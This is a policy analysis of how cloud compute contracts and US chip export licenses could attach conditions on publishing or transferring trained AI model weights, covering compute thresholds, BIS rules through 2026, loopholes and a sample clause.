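# Attaching Weight-Release Conditions to Cloud Compute Contracts and Chip Export Licenses

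## What a weight-release condition is and why it would be attached to compute

A weight-release condition is a term that makes access to computer chips, or to computing time, depend on how the customer handles the artificial intelligence (AI) model it trains with them. A company that sells chips or rents out a data center can set such a term, and so can a government that decides which chips may leave the country. The customer might promise, for example, to guard the finished model against theft or not to publish it. Such terms already exist. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licenses, and its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a firm applying to ship certain AI chips to China to verify that a buyer who rents them out will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without official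 authorization.

### Weights, training and running a model

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has about 405 billion of them. Anyone who has a model's weights and some standard software can run the model and modify it.

Training sets a model's weights, which start out more or less random. The developer feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, according to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that reported on open models under a 2023 executive order.

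Engineers measure the size of this effort as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. In January 2025 BIS set a threshold of 10^26 operations, treating training compute as a reasonable proxy for how capable a model is, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS has since dropped the control that used this threshold. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^26 of them. Twenty thousand such chips, each sustaining that rate in parallel, would finish in about two months.

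Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the weights and takes far less hardware than training it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B privately. At the model's original precision, the weights fill at least 810 gigabytes, which requires eleven of Nvidia's H100 chips, or twelve to handle the longest inputs. Rounding the weights to half that precision reduces the requirement to eight chips. At roughly $25,000 each, the chips would cost between $200,000 and $300,000 before servers and electricity, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a company or a government. Changing the model's behavior through fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on new data) also takes only a small fraction of the original data and compute.

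The idea of a weight-release condition depends on the difference between the thousands of chips it takes to make such a model and the dozen or so it takes to use it.

### Why nobody can recall an open release

In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A closed developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through a website or programming interface. There are stages in between, such as giving the weights to vetted researchers first.

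A developer that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it, block accounts or shut the model off. It loses these controls when it releases the weights openly. The developer can remove the file from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can pass them on. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers share files with each other and no single party controls distribution. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune away the developer's safeguards and distribute the altered version.

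The same properties are why many people want open models. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and speakers of a language that the developer neglected can adapt one to it. NTIA therefore judges a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond closed models, older technologies and the open models already in circulation. The test is sensible but hard to apply in time. Most research on what open models can do uses models that developers have already released, and NTIA concedes that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after release. The problem is even harder for a condition attached to compute, because the parties have to agree on it before the model exists. This is one reason to rely on training compute, which is among the few things about a future model that a customer can state in advance.

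### Why compute is the proposed point of control

Some developers of the most capable models would clearly decline to join a voluntary agreement to withhold weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have kept publishing models that compete on price with the closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source, but in the same speech he asked for security and controllability. Webster thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance the two.

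A government can also go to the developer directly. In a letter on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The legal basis was shaky. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats it as an open question whether a company "exports" anything when a user abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. The letter still had immediate effect because Anthropic is an American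 company, but it would have had no effect on a developer in Hangzhou.

That developer does need chips, or a data center that has them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out at length the argument for regulating through compute, and this need is the core of it. Developers train advanced models in data centers that house tens of thousands of specialized chips. Building one costs so much that many developers instead use infrastructure as a service (IaaS), renting raw computing capacity and running their own software on it. Heim and colleagues call the companies that supply this capacity compute providers. Few of them operate at the required scale, and a rule aimed at the largest training runs would affect only customers who spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars on a job. Governments have enforced rules through private firms before. Airlines verify passengers'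 identities and deny boarding, and banks keep records and stop suspicious payments.

The think tank Chatham House is more skeptical, and its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve their models through more efficient algorithms and better design, without a matching increase in computing power. DeepSeek built highly competitive open models while US export controls were limiting its supply of chips. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a condition that starts at a fixed number of operations will miss more and more models of that capability. Compute still matters, though. Chatham House accepts that the controls constrain Chinese companies, and a lab with both efficient algorithms and chips will normally beat a lab with only the algorithms. The objection is stronger against using compute to keep a known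 capability out of circulation for years than against using it to reach the few largest runs at any one time.

### Who can bind whom

Five parties stand along the route from a chip to a published model, and each can impose terms only on those it deals with.

| Party | What it controls | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Permission to export | The exporter, through the license; the data center operator abroad, through promises that the exporter must collect |
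| Chip maker | The supply of chips | Its buyers, through the sales contract |
| Exporter (often the chip maker itself, or a server company) | The shipment | The ultimate consignee, meaning the party abroad that finally receives the goods |
| Data center operator | Computing time | The developer who rents it, through the service contract |
| Developer | The weights | Whoever receives the weights, through a license on the model |

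A condition set at the top of the chain has to pass through every contract or license below it to reach the weights, and the last of these, the developer's model license, is the weakest. Developers often publish models under licenses that restrict use and redistribution, but NTIA notes that these can be hard to enforce.

One company can also be more than one link in the chain. Meta supplies computing power mostly to itself, and Google both trains models and rents out data centers. When a developer supplies its own compute, there is no service contract to attach a condition to, so the condition would have to be part of the chip sale or the law. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover this internal supply too, since a company could otherwise escape it by labeling its usage as internal.

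Renting creates another gap, because a developer can use chips in a country without having imported any there. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips that they know will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS says the change brings its treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments.

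### What the customer would promise

A customer can make four promises about the weights: to secure them, to limit their transfer, not to publish them, and to allow audits. A training run subject to any of these promises is a covered run.

Securing the weights means keeping thieves and spies away from the file. Developers who sell access to closed models already have a commercial reason to do this, and a compute provider can do part of the work because the file is stored on its machines. A limit on transfer covers deliberate handovers, such as when a developer places its model in a partner's data center, sells a copy to a large client or sends one to a foreign subsidiary. The condition would allow only named recipients or require permission for each transfer.

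A company that sells access to a closed model gives up nothing by promising not to publish its weights, but a company that wins customers by giving its weights away would lose its business. Good security doesn't make the promise redundant, because a developer could guard its weights flawlessly for six months and then publish them.

Audits let someone check whether the customer is keeping its other promises, which the supplier's own records can't fully show. Heim and colleagues find that compute providers can probably tell from billing data and basic hardware data whether a job is a large training run and how much compute it has used. Finer details, such as what data was used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, would require access to the customer's code and data, which the customer can refuse if there is no audit clause.

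### A contract term and a license term

A cloud company can put a weight-release condition in its service contract without new legislation. It can then refuse customers who will not sign, and suspend customers who break the condition or sue them for damages. But enforcement is up to the company, which may quietly waive the condition to keep a large account. If it insists, the customer may move to a competitor that doesn't require one.

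An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the United States, BIS issues these licenses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter that breaches a license condition breaks the law as well as an agreement, and competitors subject to the same rules cannot offer a way around the condition. US rules also treat some domestic dealings as exports, namely releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals, and Khawam notes that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic required a license for foreign persons both inside and outside the United States. But a sale from one American company to another for domestic use does not ordinarily need an export license, so a weight-release condition on chips that an American developer buys for training in the United States would have to come from a contract or a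 separate law.

License terms can also change abruptly. BIS issued its January 2026 rule without prior notice or public comment, which the 2018 Act allows, and the rule took effect the day it was published. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the source of the 10^26 line, in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. A developer planning a training run two years ahead cannot be sure which license conditions will apply to it.

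### How the supplier's hold weakens

Timing is the main difficulty for every version of the idea, because the promises about transfer and publication mostly fall due after the developer has copied out the weights. Before training begins, the supplier can refuse to supply the compute. During the run, a compute provider can still halt the job, since the machines and the half-trained weights are in its building. Once the run ends, the developer can take the weights elsewhere. The 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second line in about eleven minutes, and the developer could then run the model on a dozen chips somewhere else.

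A chip seller's leverage weakens even earlier, at delivery. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that BIS has "almost zero leverage" over Chinese buyers once the chips have left the United States. Nvidia's H200 has no remote off switch. The threat to refuse future sales does little to deter a buyer who can acquire hundreds of thousands of chips in a single transaction, and BIS might never find out that somebody had moved weights across a network inside China. IAPS is describing the least favorable case, a buyer in a rival state whose large order has already been filled. A data center operator elsewhere who wants next year's chips has more to lose.

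A compute supplier keeps some leverage over a developer after training ends. The developer will probably want to train a successor, which it can't do on a dozen chips. Serving a popular model to millions of people also takes a lot of hardware, and NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where a provider could cut them off. But this leverage works only on a developer that expects to need the supplier again, and it doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded. A supplier that wants a firmer guarantee has to get it before training starts, while the developer still needs the machines.

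## Choosing what to require and which models it covers

A supplier has to get the customer's promises before training starts, so the drafter writes them for a model that does not yet exist. The drafter has to specify which acts the promises forbid, which files they cover, how large a training run must be for them to apply, how long they last and who can lift them.

### The forbidden act

Publishing model weights offers them to anyone, unlike a transfer to a specific recipient. The phrase "widely available" in the title of NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes an outcome in which the public can get the weights, by download or some other route.

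If the clause forbids only transfer, a developer that posts the weights on its own website can argue that it gave them to nobody and that other people downloaded them. A judge might well reject this argument, but one extra phrase in the clause would rule it out. A broad ban on transfer also interferes with ordinary business, because a developer that rents servers from a second cloud company to run its model has to copy the weights there.

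A clause that forbids only publication is too narrow. The developer could still sell copies to five hundred businesses under confidentiality agreements, and one careless customer could put the model on the internet. A ban on making weights "widely available" might cover those sales, if a court decides that five hundred customers is wide enough, but it would not cover sending a single copy to a foreign army.

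A model can be public even if its license restricts commercial use. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model as a 1.56-terabyte download that anyone can get. Its license, as the newsletter Interconnected explains, requires companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a deal with Moonshot before they resell access to the model.

Release conditions may also need to cover models that are too big for most people to run, because users can rent chips by the hour and smaller models can be distilled from large ones. Solaiman and colleagues note that small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer.

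None of the three phrases covers a developer that sells access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own servers. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 treated such access as an export. A weight-release condition should expressly permit hosted access, because the income from it lets the developer afford the promise not to release the weights. The clause also needs to prohibit the developer from giving copies to anyone except named recipients who accept the same terms, and from offering the weights to people it has not identified.

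### Which weights

NTIA distinguishes the weights from pre-training (the long first stage, on general data), the intermediate checkpoints a developer saves during training, and the weights of fine-tuned versions. If a release clause covers only "the model", the developer can argue that this means the finished product.

Checkpoints are easy to overlook. If a condition starts at 10^26 operations and a training run uses 1.2 × 10^26, a checkpoint saved four-fifths of the way through has used 9.6 × 10^25. That is below the threshold, but the checkpoint is probably almost as capable as the final model. It may be more dangerous to publish, since developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training. The clause should therefore define the covered run and cover every file it produces.

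Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a clause that applied a compute threshold to each round of training separately would miss fine-tuned versions. Developers can also round the weights to lower precision, delete some of them or merge two models, using hardly any compute and no new data. Each of these changes produces a file that differs from the original.

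Developers can also stay under a threshold by building on earlier models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model after training it, and using unusually large amounts of compute to run it. Covering the first three requires a cumulative count that includes the compute of any earlier model whose weights the developer reused. Counting training operations can't cover the fourth, because the extra compute is used after training. *Beyond Training* finds that every existing threshold regime applies to training compute and none imposes a duty on inference.

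Distillation is harder still to cover. The developer trains a second model to imitate a strong model's answers to a great many questions. No weights are copied, so a clause about copies and modified copies does not cover the second model, which may have much of the first one's ability. But a clause covering every model trained on another model's outputs would be far too broad. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that thirty-two companies and industry groups, in a July 2026 joint statement, described distillation as a widely used development technique and asked lawmakers not to confuse it with unlawful copying. A workable clause would cover distillation only by the customer and its affiliates, and only where the new model learned chiefly from the covered one.

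### Where to draw the line

The simplest threshold is a fixed number of training operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify models with "systemic risk", and the AI Diffusion Rule used 10^26, with an exemption for open weights. There is no agreement on the right number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would prohibit training runs above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

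A training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations would probably cover tens of models by now, but nobody outside the laboratories can list them, because most closed models of 2026 have no published compute estimate. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above the threshold. It projected about 10 such models by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80. Far fewer have individual published estimates. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and its later data add Grok 4.

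The leading open models are easier to place and fall on the other side of the line. The table uses data from Epoch AI, whose capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
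| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Open | 9.7 × 10^24 | 150 |

A condition that applied from 10^26 operations of training compute would have covered Grok 4 and none of the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Grok 4's score nine months later with about a fiftieth of the compute. Size was a poor guide to capability even in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models of its time, although xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any other model.

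Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not solve this. By Epoch's estimate, DeepSeek V4 Pro would still be 3 percent below it, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, would be above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold needs regular revision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. A contract can put the threshold in a schedule that the parties update before each new training run.

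Whatever compute threshold the clause sets, it has to define which computation counts. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights toward the attempts that scored well. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, and a customer could leave that out by describing it as running the model. The EU's method gives less room for this because it counts whatever the hardware did, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and their average utilization. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, applies the method and adds a separate entry for 32 chips that ran the grading models during reinforcement learning. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second for a month, they would add about 8 × 10^22 operations, which is less than a thousandth of 10^26, so leaving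 graders out would hardly matter at that scale. Leaving out the attempts could matter because they take up much more of the computation.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is a bigger loophole. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per weight, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could write ten trillion tokens for about 8 × 10^24 operations. A clause can count those operations, but they are only 8 percent of the threshold. The new model gets its ability from the old one, which took far more operations to train. A cumulative count would include those operations only if the clause treated distillation, or training on another model's output, like the reuse of weights.

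The drafter could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, rather than at a fixed number. This would keep the list of covered models short. Epoch finds that three models have passed such a threshold in a typical year, and its middle projection for 2030 is eleven. But by Epoch's figures the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so a model as big as today's largest would fall below the threshold in about eighteen months, however dangerous it was.

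A threshold that moves with the best open model follows NTIA's idea of marginal risk most closely. The customer may publish any model that is no more capable than what people can already download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open models have trailed the closed frontier by four months since January 2026, so this condition would typically delay the release of a frontier model's weights by a few months. Any developer not bound by the condition could end the delay early for everyone by publishing a better model. A model might also match the best open one on an overall score but be well ahead of it in biology.

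This is the argument for testing the dangerous skill itself, which governments have begun to do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 while it was available only on Moonshot's own service. Their joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found its hacking abilities well below those of the most recent leading models. A test like this can flag a small, efficient model that no operation count would cover, but the standard it applies can be unclear. In August the White House showed AI companies a framework for voluntary tests of closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the framework, developers and officials may read that phrase differently.

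A tester should also try to strip the model's safeguards, since NTIA's definition of a dual-use model includes one that somebody "could easily modify" to become dangerous. But a document signed before training can't rely on a test alone, because there is no model to test yet. An operation count is best used to determine which training runs need a test, and the test results can then determine what happens to the weights. *Beyond Training* similarly calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen.

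### Duration, research access and waivers

The promise to guard the weights should last as long as they are secret, but the promise not to publish them should expire, because a leading model may be ordinary a year later. If open models stay about four months behind the leading ones, a twelve-month ban is already cautious. The ban should start when training ends, since it could otherwise expire before the model exists if the developer signs two years ahead. The clause also has to say that it survives the end of the supply contract, or the customer could escape it by closing its account.

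Researchers need an exception, but it doesn't have to give them a copy of the weights. NTIA describes early access for vetted researchers and staged releases that allow time for problems to appear, which it says can take weeks, months or sometimes years. A drafter who wants tighter control can let named researchers work with the weights on machines that the developer or supplier runs. This is enough to study how a model works or how easily its safeguards can be removed. It is less useful to a university that wants to build on the model for years, and it lets the developer choose its own critics unless someone else approves the list of researchers.

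The supplier alone should not have the power to waive the condition. It might grant a waiver to keep a large customer. Worse, some cloud companies also sell their own closed models, and they could enforce the ban against an open competitor while waiving it for a company they favor. If an official body decides instead, its policy can change with the administration, and it may not explain its decisions. Xinhua reports that the White House does not intend to publish its testing framework, which would leave a refused developer with no published standard to cite in an appeal. A waiver should be in writing, be based on a test result and come with published reasons.

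### Whether to restrict open release at all

In 2024, after taking 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government gather evidence, build its own expertise and prepare to act if the risks grew. It also wanted officials to watch indicators such as the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones.

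The lag between closed models and comparable open ones is now short. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open models performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch, which measures general capability, found that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025 but was still a matter of months.

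The politics changed too. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. After the launch of Kimi K3, the Trump administration reportedly revived a plan to ban Chinese models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, considers such a ban nearly impossible to enforce once people can download the weights. The thirty-two companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, issued their joint statement in the same week. They argued that open weights keep an organization's data private, make it less dependent on one provider, put pressure on prices and let outsiders look for flaws. They also argued that defenders need models of comparable strength because attackers already use advanced AI. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks"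 and that modified copies are hard to trace.

Some of these companies have an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models. OpenAI's signature is more telling because its leading products are closed. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House left American open models out of its testing framework in August, although Xinhua adds that officials may include them after a jump in capability. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance was still pressing lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models, mainly because of cost.

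The argument for limits is that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Few people who make this argument want a ban. Hedlin wants the United States to build its own safer open models. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that publishing the weights should not excuse developers from reducing foreseeable risks. An essay in Just Security warns that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would effectively end open access. It proposes deciding model by model.

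Much of this disagreement is about models below the frontier, where the case for openness is strong. The joint statement recommends efficient, specialized models for most work and frontier-scale ones only for the hardest problems. On that reasoning, delaying the release of the few strongest models by some months would do most users little harm. The signatories' best reply is their point about defenders, because a hospital's security team needs the strong model as soon as an attacker has it. But hosted access can serve the security team, and a developer can cut off an attacker who uses it. This supports a narrow, temporary limit on releasing weights but, at least on the evidence of 2026, not a general one.

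### A sample clause and three cases

A clause along these lines might read:

> 1. A model is a Covered Model if the Customer uses the Supplier's chips or computing time to train it and its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. Training compute includes reinforcement learning, generating synthetic training data, and the training compute of any earlier model whose weights the Customer reuses.
> 2. These terms apply to a Covered Model's final weights, every checkpoint, and any weights the Customer or its affiliates make by altering them. They also apply to any model that the Customer or its affiliates train mainly on a Covered Model's outputs.
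> 3. The Customer shall give copies of the weights only to recipients that it has named to the Supplier and that accept these terms, and shall not offer the weights to anyone else. It shall protect the weights to the standard in Schedule A and report any loss within 72 hours. It may let users run the model, and approved researchers study the weights, on servers that it or a named recipient controls.
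> 4. The Customer may publish the weights if the Tester finds that the model, after an attempt to remove its safeguards, either stays below the danger levels in Schedule B or is no more dangerous than a model whose weights are already public. The Tester shall report within 60 days.
> 5. The ban on publication ends 12 months after training, unless the Tester has found within the past six months that the model still fails the test in clause 4. Only the Tester may waive a term, in writing and with published reasons. These terms continue after the supply agreement ends.

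If an intruder copies the weights and posts them on a file-sharing network, the Customer has neither given nor offered them to anyone, so it is in breach only if its security fell short of Schedule A or it kept quiet about the leak for more than 72 hours. But the weights now count as "already public" under paragraph 4, so the model is compared with its own leaked copy and the Customer may publish it. A developer could therefore escape the ban by arranging its own leak. To prevent this, the comparison should exclude any copy that escaped from the Customer. Other customers should still be able to compare their models with the leaked one, because the public already has access to its dangerous capabilities.

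Kimi K3 is a real example of a staged release. Moonshot opened the model to users of its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The clause would allow the first step without a test, but the second would have to wait for the Tester, which could take 60 days instead of eleven. The extra seven weeks would be a large part of a four-month lag, so a developer would have good reason to demand a faster test. The joint British and American assessment would not have settled the matter. It covered only cyber skills and compared K3 with the strongest recent models, so it would help only if Schedule B defined the danger level relative to those models. The clause also might not have applied to K3, which would have qualified only if it used seventeen times as many operations as Kimi K2.5, or seventeen times an estimated 5.8 × 10^24.

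The clause covers distilled models only when the Customer or its affiliates train them. If the Customer trains a small model chiefly on the answers of its large one, paragraph 2 covers the small model at any size. The Customer could avoid this by taking just under half of the training data from the large model, but a lower threshold could cover half the industry. The clause does not bind an outsider who buys ordinary access and collects the answers. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official alleged something similar in July 2026, that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's boss disagreed with the official's account. To deal with such buyers, the Supplier would have to make the Customer forbid distillation in its terms of service and watch for accounts that collect answers in bulk.

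## Conditions on trained weights in US chip export rules

A private supplier would have to negotiate such a clause with each customer. The US government has already written terms about trained weights into its chip export rules, and it has changed its approach several times since January 2025. BIS issued all four measures below.

| Date | Measure | What it does about weights | Position in December 2026 |
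|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Requires a license to send certain closed weights abroad | Never enforced; BIS removed the weight control in November 2026 |
| May 2025 | Policy statement on AI training | Warns that training a model for Chinese military or weapons use may require a license | Guidance on older rules about end use |
| January 2026 | Rule on H200-class chips for China and Macau | Makes the exporter verify a promise about who receives the weights | In force, apparently unchanged |
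| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | Requires a license when a data center rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | In force; BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 |

### How a license reaches a data center abroad

Suppose an American server maker sells machines with Nvidia H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai, which rents them to a local AI developer. The server maker is the one that applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for the export license. BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, part of the EAR, allows only a person in the United States to apply for a license to export from there. The license covers the items, uses and parties described in the application. BIS's *Issuance of licenses* then requires the server maker to tell the cloud company, and any end users named on the license, which conditions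 apply to them. BIS requires this notice to be in writing, and a license can also require the server maker to collect signed acknowledgments.

BIS can write a promise about weights into the license as a condition, or it can require the exporter to certify the promise before it will consider the application favorably. The January 2026 rule uses certifications. The EAR incorporate the certifications of applicants and consignees into the regulations, so a false certification breaks the law just as a breached condition does. A certification also remains in effect after the sale. The enforcement part of the EAR, which Chan Robles' *Title 15* reproduces, requires anyone who has made one to notify BIS in writing when a material fact changes. If the server maker learned that the developer had given its weights to an undisclosed company, the server maker would have to tell BIS.

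In December 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally stopped including conditions in its licenses that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already impose, such as a ban on military end use, according to its answers to exporters' questions. The general regulations don't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights it trained itself, so a promise not to publish them has to appear in a license or a specific rule.

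BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice and can order a shipment in transit to turn back. This gives it leverage over chips that have not arrived.

License conditions also lapse if the item stops needing a license, although the exporter and the foreign consignee remain responsible for earlier violations. If BIS decided in 2029 that the H200 was too old to control, a weight condition attached to H200 licenses would end that day for every model trained on those chips, however capable the models were. A drafter who wants the condition to outlast the chip control should also put it in the sales contract.

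### Weights as a controlled item

The Diffusion Rule was more direct and controlled the weights themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule created an export control code, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the code covered every value a model learned in a training process of 10^26 operations or more. Sending such weights abroad required a license, with an exception for companies in a list of allied countries.

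BIS exempted open weights. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer computing operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced open-weight one, with capability judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. Companies could decide for themselves whether their models qualified or ask BIS to confirm it.

This was a sensible attempt to tie the threshold to what people could already download, but efficient open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro undermined it. Read literally, the test would have kept Grok 4 under export control because xAI used far more operations to train it than DeepSeek needed, even though anyone could download an equally good model. Comparing the models' scores directly would have avoided this.

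A developer needed a license to send its weights to a partner in India, but because the rule exempted open weights, it could post the same file online for anyone to download without one. The rule therefore restricted private transfers but not publication, the opposite of what a condition against open release would do. This mattered little in January 2025, because no known model had yet been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

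The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also controlled weights that had never been in the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to things made abroad with American technology, usually products such as chips from a foreign factory that uses American tools. The *AI Diffusion Rule* treated the US-technology chips in a foreign data center as the "plant" and the model weights as its product. An Indian developer that trained a large model on Nvidia chips in Mumbai could have needed American permission to send the weights to a partner abroad.

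This is the closest the United States has come to a legal rule that applies to weights wherever they go because of the chips used to train them. The weights themselves became subject to US law, so the rule did not depend on anyone's promise. But to enforce it, BIS would still have had to discover that a file had moved between two foreign companies.

The rule added more contract-like conditions for validated end users, which are data centers abroad that BIS had approved in advance. According to the text still carried in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, these data centers could store controlled weights only in approved locations. They could fine-tune a controlled model with no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that allows 2.5 × 10^25, more than twice the estimated total for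 DeepSeek V4 Pro. The limit would have stopped a data center from disguising a full training run as fine-tuning, but it allowed enough computation to change a model's behavior considerably.

The export rules gave cloud companies in the United States a warning about weights instead of a condition. The EAR list "red flags", signs that a sale may lead to an illegal export, and a company that ignores one has a hard time claiming later that it knew nothing. Red flag 28, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains, concerned an IaaS provider in the United States that trains an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hands over the weights. Giving weights to a company in the United States is normally a domestic transaction, but the subsidiary might send them to its parent. A careful provider would have asked who owned the customer and where the weights were going, and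 would have refused the job if it got no good answer.

### A rule that BIS never enforced

The Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule, but the rule's text stayed in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury says companies have to make risk-based decisions about whether to comply. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to determine whether the press release was itself legally a "rule."

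The replacement took far longer than the announcement suggested. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later. In May 2026 the official text of the EAR still included instructions for developers on how to ask whether 4E091 covered their model. A developer that sent weights covered by 4E091 abroad that month would have broken a written rule that the government had said it would not enforce. Most companies could accept that, but it would have been harder for a company whose bank or insurer asked it to confirm that it complied with all export regulations.

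BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes, so any private contract that used it to identify covered models now refers to a code that no longer exists. A contract that states its own threshold doesn't have this problem.

### The May 2025 guidance on training

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement about training AI models for customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The statement addressed a gap that BIS's own guidance had created. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

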